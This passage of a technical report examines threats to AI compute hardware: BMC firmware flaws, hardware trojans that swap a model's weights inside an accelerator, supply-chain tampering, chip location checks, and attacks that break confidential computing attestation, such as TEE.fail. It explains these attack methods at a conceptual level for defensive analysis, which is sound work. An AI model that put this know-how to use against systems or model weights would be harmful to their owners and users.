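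To exploit any of the three flaws, an attacker must have administrator access to the BMC or trick an administrator into installing a malicious image. This helps explain why the two later flaws have medium severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4. Those scores seem too low for a GPU cloud, where Lava found factory passwords in use and where an attacker may mainly want to keep access after the server passes to the next tenant.

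Supermicro said it was "not aware of any malicious use" of the flaws it fixed in January 2025. CISA's assessments list no exploitation of the two later flaws either, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-7937* (2025) and MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025). This is only moderately reassuring, because few owners inspect BMC firmware and an implant could report the version the owner expects.

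Even with a correct signature check, an attacker could stay on a BMC in other ways. Moore found that one maker's BMCs accept unsigned backups of their settings, and that a doctored backup can add a program that runs as root at every start. The firmware remains genuine, so checking its signature doesn't reveal the program, and a reset doesn't remove it. On another maker's BMCs, the key for checking updates is in a file that an attacker can replace.

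### Attacks that have left the laboratory

Most of the BMC attacks that researchers have demonstrated have no known criminal use, but criminals have carried out a few. Moore traces these back to 2017 and 2018, when attackers began using CVE-2017-12542, a flaw in HPE's BMCs, and the JungleSec ransomware group broke into systems through BMCs. Lava found a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin on the login page of an HPE server. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker encrypted anything, but they clearly had enough access to edit the page.

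The best official evidence concerns CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, the firmware family in which Eclypsium had reported serious flaws in 2023. Eclypsium's *BMC&C* reported that MegaRAC runs on millions of devices from several leading manufacturers. The new flaw lets an outsider bypass the login by adding false information to a web request, and has the maximum severity score of 10. SecurityWeek noted that it resembles one of the 2023 flaws but could not tell whether an incomplete fix had caused it.

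CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of known exploited flaws on 25 June 2025, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. GCVE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025) lists exploitation as active and the attack as automatable. Neither record shows whether any target was an AI cluster.

| Flaw or implant | Equipment | What it allows | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-12542 | HPE BMCs | Access without a password | Attacks from 2017 or 2018 |
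| iLOBleed | HPE iLO 4 | Survives reinstallation, wipes disks | Found on working servers in 2021 |
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI MegaRAC | Skips the login | On CISA's exploited list since June 2025 |
| CVE-2024-10237, CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198 | Supermicro BMCs | Installs malicious firmware | Laboratory only |
| CVE-2026-20093 | Cisco servers and appliances | Changes any user's password without a login | None known in April 2026 |
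| Moore's 123 findings | 31 makers | Varies, mostly with an account | Laboratory tests and harmless scans |

Cisco released a fix for the flaw described in Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026), but offered no other remedy for owners who couldn't install it.

The real attacks in the table exploited old or simple flaws that owners had not fixed. None is known to have involved model theft, but a thief who controlled a BMC would have good reason to stay hidden, and the victims who noticed attacks were mostly those whose disks or login pages had changed.

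### The extra controller on NVIDIA's GPU boards

Servers for large models often contain an NVIDIA HGX board, which carries several GPUs and has its own controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC). The server's BMC communicates with the HMC to manage the GPUs. An attacker who takes over the BMC may therefore be able to compromise the GPU board as well.

NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) describes such a flaw on boards with eight GPUs from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. An administrator of the BMC could become an administrator of the HMC, and from there run code, read or change data, or stop the GPUs from working. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same outcome on the next generation, the GB200, GB300 and B300. Both records give the cause as debugging access that was too easy to reach, so NVIDIA seems to have made the same type of mistake twice, though not necessarily the identical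 one.

The Hopper flaw has a severity score of 8.1, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025). The later flaw has a lower score, 6.7, mainly because NVIDIA assumed damage beyond the HMC itself only when scoring the first. Since the descriptions are otherwise almost identical, the lower score is poor evidence that the newer boards are safer. CISA's assessment of the later flaw lists no exploitation, and at least one affected version, labelled a "dev drop", appears to be a development release that few customers would have used.

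NVIDIA has fixed the Hopper flaw, but a provider that cleans only the server's BMC after a break-in could still leave a modified HMC in place. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an implant that survives in the HMC.

### Firmware on GPUs and network cards

There is much less public evidence about the firmware inside GPUs, partly because NVIDIA keeps most of it closed. NVIDIA's fixes for the Hopper boards addressed one flaw at this level, CVE-2024-0141. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA Hopper HGX 8-GPU* (2025), an administrator could make an unsupported change through the GPU's start-up firmware and stop the GPU from working. This is a nuisance for the owner, but it doesn't let an attacker remain on the system or read model weights.

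No published attack appears to have put lasting malicious firmware on a data-centre GPU. The signature checks are probably part of the reason, but the closed code also keeps independent researchers from examining the firmware. The Supermicro case shows that a signature check can look sound until someone reads its code.

Network cards are a more realistic concern because some of them are themselves computers. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 has its own BMC, and Moore included it in his tests. In a cloud, such a card can handle the provider's networking and storage for a server, so an attacker who controls it might be able to watch or change a tenant's traffic. The OpenBMC flaw gives an attacker a possible way in from the management network.

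Ordinary network cards, power supplies and GPU boards also share an internal management connection with the server's BMC. The BMC requests a description from each component without verifying the component's identity. Moore found BMC software that used the lengths given in these replies without checking them, so a malicious component could overrun the BMC's memory before any signature check. None of the real attacks he lists began this way. An attacker would first have to take over the firmware of a component already in the server, or get a counterfeit or second-hand part installed.

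## Altered chips and boards in the supply chain

A GPU passes through many companies before a cloud provider switches it on, and staff at any of them could alter it. An owner can overwrite malicious firmware, as IBM began to do between customers, but an altered chip has to be replaced, and someone has to notice the alteration first.

People use "supply-chain attack" for several things. A hardware trojan is a change to the chip's own circuits. An added component is an extra part soldered to a board whose original chips may all be genuine. Counterfeit and reused parts are usually a financial fraud, in which a dealer sells a copy, a factory reject or a worn-out chip as new. Interception means opening a parcel on its way to the buyer to add a component, swap a part or load malicious firmware.

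### From design files to the repair bench

NVIDIA designs its GPUs and pays other companies to make them. Its engineers combine their own circuits with ready-made ones from other firms. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon through patterned plates called masks. Packaging companies mount the chip beside its memory, and contract manufacturers solder the package to a board and build the server. A few years later, the board may go to a repair shop or a second-hand dealer.

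| Step | What someone could change | Who could do it | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Extra logic in the design files or in a bought-in block | A designer, a block supplier, or anyone who intercepts the files | A review of the design by someone independent |
| Fabrication | The layout, just before production | Staff at the foundry or mask maker | Microscope images that differ from the design |
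| Packaging | An extra chip, different memory, or a false label on a reject | Packaging and testing companies | X-rays, electrical tests |
| Board assembly | An added component or a substitute part | Contract manufacturers and their subcontractors | Differences from the drawings or from a trusted board |
| Shipping | Components, firmware, or the whole device | Carriers, thieves, intelligence agencies | Broken seals, unexplained delays |
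| Resale and repair | Worn or fake parts, altered firmware | Dealers, repairers, previous owners | Serial numbers, signs of wear, failures under load |

Changes made early in the supply chain reach more machines but are harder to target at a particular customer. An altered mask affects every chip made with it, and most of those chips will go to customers who don't interest the attacker. An attacker who tampers with a single parcel knows who will receive it, but must repeat the work for every target.

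### A model that changes only inside the accelerator

Makers test chips before selling them, so a trojan has to stay inactive during the tests. Its trigger is the condition that sets it off, such as a particular value on a set of wires or a counter reaching a certain number. Once triggered, it might leak a key, stop the chip or change a result. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values a second would probably need centuries to find it.

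Whoever makes a chip doesn't know which AI model it will run, which makes it harder to design a trojan that attacks the model. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, solved this by making the trojan programmable. An attacker adds it to an accelerator during design or manufacture, without any replacement weights. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker or an accomplice extracts the model from a device, works out which weights to replace, and loads the replacements into the trojan. An attacker could therefore put the trojan in every chip and later activate it only for chosen victims.

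The researchers tested the idea on a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, running on an FPGA. Xilinx publishes this design in encrypted form, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses, and the researchers say an attacker could decrypt the design, change it and encrypt it again. They targeted VGG-16, an image classifier trained to recognise German traffic signs, and tried to make it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain patch appeared in the picture.

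Like the FPGA circuits that Deep-Dup attacked, this accelerator fetches its weights from main memory a batch at a time. The trojan compares the address of each batch with its own short list of addresses. When an address matches, the trojan replaces selected 16-byte lines with the attacker's versions as they enter the accelerator's memory, without adding any delay. The accelerator then does its arithmetic correctly, but on the wrong weights.

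Every replaced line takes up space in the trojan, so the attacker wants to change as few weights as possible. The obvious approach, minimising the number of changes, fails because of quantisation, which rounds the weights to a small set of values to save memory. With 8 bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 255

If all the weights lie between −1 and 1, the step is about 0.008. If the attacker raises one weight to 7, the step becomes about 0.031 and nearly all the other weights round to different numbers. In one of the researchers' tests, two changes were enough before quantisation, but they were so large that 43,739 weights differed after it. When the researchers also penalised the size of the changes, they needed seven, and the other weights stayed the same after quantisation.

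Seven changes were meant to fool the model on 90% of stop signs with the patch, but they worked less well on the accelerator. With 30 changes, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time, and more changes raised this to about 83% at most. The patch covered 6.25% of the picture, and the trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed around 94%, the same as for the clean model after quantisation.

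The 30 weights make up far less of the model than the 0.069% that Warnecke and colleagues report. VGG-16 has more than 14 million weights, and their figure fits only its final layer, which has about 44,000.

The demonstration left out one of the harder parts of the attack, which is secretly sending data to the trojan after the chip is sold. The researchers loaded the replacement weights by reloading the FPGA's bitstream, but a GPU's circuits are fixed, so an attacker would need another hidden way to send them. Large language models would also be harder to target. A GPU server may put the weights at different addresses each time it starts, so the trojan would probably have to recognise the weights themselves. Warnecke and colleagues consider the attack realistic for states and multinational corporations, which seems right for a car or a weapon that runs one fixed model for years. For a cloud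 GPU that runs a new model every few months, stealing an administrator's password is much easier.

### Why checking the weights finds nothing

A company can protect its weights by storing a hash of the file and comparing it with a fresh one before each use. This detects any change to the file or to the copy in main memory, but this attack changes neither. It swaps the weights after the accelerator has read the genuine ones, and the attacker's versions never leave the chip. Tools that search a model for backdoors also miss the attack, because they examine the clean model.

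The owner has to check the accelerator's outputs instead. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running many inputs both on the accelerator and in ordinary software on another processor, then comparing the results. Without the patch, however, both will nearly always give the same traffic sign. Comparing the model's raw scores should be more sensitive, because the trojan replaces the weights on every run, with or without the patch. Small rounding differences are normal on GPUs and would make a subtle change harder to spot.

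Sending the weights to the accelerator in a different order would stop this trojan from finding its targets, but the trojan would still be in the chip and the owner would not know about it.

### Comparing a chip with its design

The most direct way to find a trojan is to look at the circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes an experiment that Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues published in 2023 as *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They had four chips, made with 28-, 40-, 65- and 90-nanometre technology, and the original design files for each. They couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so a colleague made 40 small changes to the design files. The others searched for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were.

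The team stripped the chips down to their lowest layers and took several thousand images with an electron microscope. Software compared each standard cell, a small block that performs one logical operation, with the cell in the design. It found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. Modern AI accelerators have much smaller transistors, so the results for the older technologies are weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

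The software also raised 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or about one in 3,000. That is a good rate for chips of this size, but a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 at the same rate. Cleaner rooms and better microscopes would help, and the researchers expect machine learning to improve the comparison.

The examination destroys the chip, so an owner can only test samples. If someone altered the mask, one sample could reveal the change, because every chip made from that mask has it. But if someone has swapped one chip in every hundred, the owner would have to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one.

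Comparing a chip with its design files requires trustworthy files. NVIDIA could use the comparison to check its foundry, but a cloud provider that buys NVIDIA's GPUs doesn't have the design files. The comparison also wouldn't find a trojan that a designer or block supplier had put in the files, because the chip would match them.

Designers can also try to prevent changes at the foundry by leaving little free space or wiring for extra circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at 7 nanometres, which is closer to current accelerators. Four teams totalling 23 designers tried to harden layouts while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the experts could exploit. The contest used design files, not finished chips, but it suggests that careful layout alone won't stop a capable foundry employee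 from inserting a trojan.

### The public cases, from documents to accusations

Nobody has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in an AI accelerator. The best evidence of government tampering is an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) report from June 2010, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014. It describes how NSA staff diverted servers and routers on their way to chosen customers, installed devices or software that gave the agency access, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco box. Cisco complained to President Obama and later shipped some orders to addresses unconnected to the customer.

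An NSA catalogue that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 also lists an add-on component for Dell servers. It used the processor's debugging connection to keep malicious software in place. These are the agency's own documents, and nobody has seriously disputed that they are genuine. They are more than fifteen years old and concern network equipment and ordinary servers, but GPU servers travel through the same sorts of warehouses and are more valuable targets.

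The evidence for counterfeits is at least as good, because it includes a criminal conviction. In 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment, some of which reached the US military. Many of the devices were older or discarded models that counterfeiters in China had altered to look newer.

In 2020, the security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco switches, which their owner had discovered when a software update stopped them working. The counterfeiters had added circuits to bypass Cisco's check on the software, but F-Secure found no back door. The motive seems to have been profit, but buyers had unknowingly put equipment on their networks with a security check disabled.

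The best-known accusation has much weaker support. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had subcontractors add chips about the size of a grain of rice to Supermicro's server boards. According to Bloomberg, the chips let attackers access the servers through the BMC, and Amazon and Apple had found them in 2015. The report relied on 17 unnamed sources from companies and the US government.

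Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials from Amazon and Apple. Supermicro hired an outside firm, which examined samples of Supermicro's boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by the story and extended it in 2021, and Supermicro rejected the new report too.

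The attack Bloomberg described is possible, since a small component on the right wires could alter the BMC's firmware as it loads. But Bloomberg said the chips had reached almost 30 companies, and in eight years nobody has publicly produced one. A physical object is much easier to verify than an anonymous account, so the lack of one counts heavily against the story. News outlets still repeat the claim, as ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* did in November 2026.

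China's accusation against NVIDIA in 2025 gave investigators even less to examine. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator said that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shut-off in NVIDIA's chips, but it published no technical evidence. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports NVIDIA's reply that its GPUs contain no kill switches, spyware or back doors.

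NVIDIA's denial is also hard for outsiders to check, because most of its firmware is closed. However, a secret switch would be a great commercial risk for NVIDIA, and China has an interest in steering its companies towards Chinese chips. The accusation came about ten weeks after members of the US Congress proposed tracking exported chips, so the regulator may have been reacting to that plan rather than to anything in the H20.

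### How a chip can show where it is

The proposed Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. One method it could lead to checks a chip's location by measuring how long signals take to travel. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a server at a known place sends a message to the GPU, which returns an answer that proves its identity. Researchers have demonstrated this on NVIDIA's H100.

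Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond between question and answer allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A GPU that should be in Kuala Lumpur but is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, can't answer a server in Kuala Lumpur in less than 25 milliseconds.

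A smuggler can delay a GPU's response to a location check, which makes the GPU look further away, but can't speed it up. To fake a nearby GPU, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key that proves the GPU's identity. Indirect network routes also add delay, so an honest customer's GPU may look further away than it is. A GPU that never goes online doesn't respond, and the authorities would learn only that it is missing.

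An NVIDIA GPU that can prove its identity can reveal its rough location if its owner allows it to respond to queries, even though it contains no tracking device. This complicates the dispute over the H20, although disclosure with the owner's permission differs greatly from the secret tracking that China alleged.

NVIDIA now sells a service called Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, that uses network delays and data reported by GPUs to estimate their location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that customers install and manage the software themselves, its code is open, and it can't disable a GPU.

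On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also inspect sites in person. NVIDIA has not said what happens to a customer who refuses.

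### Where the legislation stands

As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March by 42 votes to 0. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

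The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says that the act would require exporters to have some security mechanism, which could be on-site audits, signed statements from companies or location trackers. Eastland similarly describes the near-final version as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Congressional Budget Office's description resolves most of a disagreement between news reports. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says that the act mandates location verification, while ZDNet Korea says that it doesn't force companies to add tracking.

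The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on exported chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require them if it chose to. Companies would also have to report evidence that someone had disabled or spoofed a mechanism. Rehman objects that the act calls for periodic audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrive.

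Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the act would only show where the processors are. It would not let anyone turn them off. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced GPU to verify a licence before it could connect.

### Whether built-in controls make chips less secure

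Supporters of the act argue that smuggling is too widespread for inspectors alone to stop. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. The original bill, reproduced in *Chip Security Act* (2025) from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, adds that better detection could let the government relax its export rules and allow larger shipments to more partner countries. NVIDIA has called the known diversion insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

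NVIDIA's main security argument is that attackers could exploit shut-off features. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) reports that the company's chief security officer called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use its GPUs. A rule for advanced data-centre GPUs might not affect most of those systems, but an attacker who could shut down a few large clusters would still do great damage.

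In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, also called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could of course track the chips, but put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes the association's objection hard to defend.

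Location checks and shut-off features carry very different risks. A location check can use an identity the GPU already has. An attacker who took over the checking servers would learn where GPUs are but couldn't stop them. Fleet Intelligence collects more than location, including how heavily customers use each GPU, and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud. A break-in to that cloud could expose the activity of many companies at once, so a check that records only location would be safer.

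A licence check needs a channel that can stop every GPU it covers. An attacker who stole the key that signs the licences, or took over the server that issues them, could shut down many owners' clusters at once. An ordinary outage might do the same. Attackers have already used a similar channel, the baseboard management controller (BMC), to control other people's servers.

Supporters of licences could point out that NVIDIA already has a similar power, because its GPUs accept only firmware it has signed, and a malicious update could disable them. But an owner can test an update on one machine first or decline to install it. A compulsory licence check would remove that choice, so it needs a much stronger justification than checking a chip's location does.

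## Attestation, confidential computing and physical attacks on them

The key that would identify a GPU in a location check can also show a customer which firmware the GPU is running. Customers can't open a rented server or read its firmware, so attestation is usually their only evidence of the hardware and firmware beneath their virtual machine. Confidential computing depends on that evidence, because customers have to decide whether a machine is safe before sending it any weights.

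### From a root of trust to a signed report

Measured boot produces the evidence. Before a program starts the next one, it computes that program's hash and adds it to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Measured boot therefore records an altered program before it runs. The program can't erase its entry afterwards, because it can't feasibly find a further entry that would make the record match that of an unaltered machine. Measured boot records programs but doesn't block them, so many machines combine it with secure boot's signature checks.

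The first program in the chain is the root of trust, which chipmakers store in permanent memory. According to Gu and colleagues, the chain on some H100 boards starts in a separate controller made by Microchip. That controller and the GPU's permanent code both check the firmware of the GPU's first security processor.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into every GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with hashes of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports, so different firmware produces a different key. The customer's software, running inside the virtual machine, then makes several checks:

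1. It follows five certificates from the GPU's key up to NVIDIA's own, using its own copy of the last one in case a compromised driver supplies a fake.
2. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It checks the signature on the report, then compares the hashes inside with NVIDIA's published values for that firmware and driver.

Only then should the customer send the key that decrypts the model, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

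Most roots of trust are closed designs. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open design that chipmakers can build into their own products, and anyone can read its circuits and firmware. NVIDIA helped to create it, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper on its two latest widely used generations, describes a root of trust on the GPU without mentioning Caliptra. So customers who rent those GPUs probably can't benefit from it yet. An open design also wouldn't prove that the factory built the chip as published.

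### What a valid report leaves open

A valid attestation report shows that a genuine key signed it and that the firmware matches a version the maker approved, but the approved firmware may still have flaws.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed such a flaw, named Fabricked, in AMD's server processors. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that a security processor inside the CPU sets up a table controlling access to each page of memory. The server's start-up firmware, which the cloud provider controls, configures the CPU's internal memory traffic. Malicious firmware could divert that traffic so the table's contents never arrived. The CPU still reported that protection was on. The host could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack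 worked every time and needed no physical access. AMD has released firmware updates.

A customer can normally insist on a report from updated firmware, but this check fails if an attacker has the secret from which the CPU derives its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting that secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone. An attacker with the secret can sign a report for a newer firmware version than the one the machine is running.

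Attestation reports also leave out some components. On servers with NVIDIA B300 GPUs, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a tenant can verify the CPU's protection and the GPU's mode, but not the software that manages the switches between GPUs or the routes it has set. The hashes cover firmware but not circuits, so a chip with a hardware trojan could produce a report that shows nothing wrong.

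### How a virtual machine and a GPU form one trusted area

NVIDIA's confidential computing needs a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine, with either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's main memory with a key that the host doesn't have. The GPU can't read this memory either.

The GPU and its driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret when they start. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. To send weights, the virtual machine encrypts them and places them in a staging buffer, an area of main memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Each message uses the next value of a counter, so the GPU rejects any old message that the host resends.

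The weights are unencrypted inside that region, so the GPU has to block all outside access to it. Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by reading every address through which the host can normally control an H100. Turning on confidential computing cut the share of addresses that returned a value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 addresses. NVIDIA doesn't publish what those addresses do. Confidential computing also restricts the baseboard management controller (BMC) to basic information about the card's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, so an intruder in the BMC shouldn't be able to read a tenant's data from the GPU.

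Gu and colleagues found smaller leaks in the traffic. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands but not the information that tracks their place in the queue. A malicious host could watch this information and might be able to change it to repeat, skip or reorder commands. How long some transfers took also revealed their size.

None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. However, NVIDIA's closed CUDA software transfers the weights, and Gu and colleagues could only infer how it protects them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

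### Hopper and Blackwell compared

Hopper was NVIDIA's first GPU generation with confidential computing and includes the H100. Its successor, Blackwell, includes the B100, B200 and B300. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) states that Hopper leaves the GPU's own memory (HBM) and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted, and that the B100 encrypts both. NVIDIA's documents support only part of this.

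| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | The same, with direct encrypted access planned |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| HBM | Unencrypted, but closed to outside access | No encryption stated in NVIDIA's documents |

On Hopper, one tenant gets all eight GPUs in a server, and the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. A reply in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to get. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, but the feature became available after the chip did, since NVIDIA (2025) still limited each protected virtual machine to one GPU in its August 2025 release notes. A customer later confirmed in another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace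 NVLink encryption?*, that the encryption worked on servers with eight B200s.

The claim about HBM encryption has no such support. NVIDIA's release notes mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU's package, but not for the B200. The white paper doesn't mention HBM encryption for either generation. Chrapek and colleagues had no B100 to test. Unless NVIDIA documents otherwise, customers should assume that weights in a B200's HBM are unencrypted. An attacker would have to open the chip's package to read them there, which is much harder than reaching a memory module on the board.

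### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on one server of eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. With it on, language models generated text about 1% to 3% more slowly on well-configured software and 30% to 40% more slowly with standard settings. Training on all eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs had to encrypt the results they exchanged.

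The difference between 3% and 40% comes largely from the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each took 15.7 microseconds with protection on and 3.45 without it. A test program that sent 181 separate commands for each step of text generation took 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single unit, the step took only 4% longer. A customer who switches on confidential computing without making changes like this could easily conclude that it is too slow.

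NVIDIA's own tests on the B300 found throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test configurations reached that figure. Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4% to 8% on an H100 running a small model, Llama 2 7B.

These figures are for a single server or GPU. Training a large model takes many servers, and NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list direct transfers between a network card and GPU memory as incompatible with confidential computing, so the data has to go through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a study in which this reduced the transfer speed between H100 machines from 40 gigabytes per second to 3. Confidential computing is therefore much more practical for serving a model than for training one across a cluster.

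### TEE.fail: reading encrypted memory with a dictionary

The GPU's protection relies on the CPU's, and in October 2025 researchers showed that an inexpensive device could defeat the CPU's. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put an interposer between a server's processor and one of its DDR5 memory modules. They could see only encrypted data, but the encryption had a weakness:

ciphertext = E(key, address, value)

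The key stays the same while the machine runs, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes a secret to one address, a digit at a time, and each digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3. An observer first watches the program write digits that the observer already knows, and notes the results:

| Digit written | Ciphertext seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | K7 |
| 1 | Q2 |
| 2 | M9 |
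| 3 | B4 |

If the observer later sees M9, K7, B4, the secret is 2, 0, 3. The observer never needs the encryption key.

The real secret was a number that Intel's software uses when it signs something. The software picks a new random number, k, for each signature and processes it in short pieces, fetching an entry from a table for each piece. The researchers matched the encrypted entries to the pieces and so recovered k. In the standard signature scheme, the signing key d then follows from

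d = (s·k − h) / r

where r and s make up the signature, h is the hash of the signed message, and all the arithmetic is modulo a known number. An outsider can learn everything on the right except k, so one observed signature is enough.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. The researchers bought an outdated signal recorder second-hand and built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Besides physical access, an attacker needs control of the host's operating system to direct the right data to the one memory channel being observed. A cloud provider's staff could have both, but another tenant normally wouldn't.

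The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which authenticates a machine's attestation reports, from an Intel server that Intel's attestation service rated as fully up to date. An attacker with this key can sign a report about any software on any computer.

The result on AMD was narrower. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine, but did not report taking AMD's attestation key. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the host's software to prevent such attacks, but they can't hide it from a device attached to the memory connection.

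Intel's earlier protection for PCs did not have this weakness, but it could cover only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. The researchers report that Intel can't change the encryption with an update, so existing processors will stay vulnerable.

### A report from someone else's GPU

The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers took no key from a GPU. A GPU's report identifies the GPU and its firmware, but not the virtual machine using the GPU. This normally causes no problem, because trusted software in the virtual machine requests the report from the GPU attached to it, and the CPU's report attests to that software.

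Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, nothing connects it to the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues forged a report of a protected virtual machine and presented it with a genuine GPU report from a different computer. They did this with two applications built on dstack, a tool for running containers under TDX. One hosted notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected, so a customer would have sent prompts or weights to a machine whose owner could read them.

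Tying each GPU report to a particular virtual machine would stop attackers from using a report from another machine. It probably wouldn't stop an attacker who has a suitable GPU, because they could still use the forged CPU report to present an unprotected machine as protected.

Similarly, a client connecting to a protected machine can verify a genuine server but send its encrypted data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw, CVE-2026-33697, affects products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

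### Other interposers, before and after

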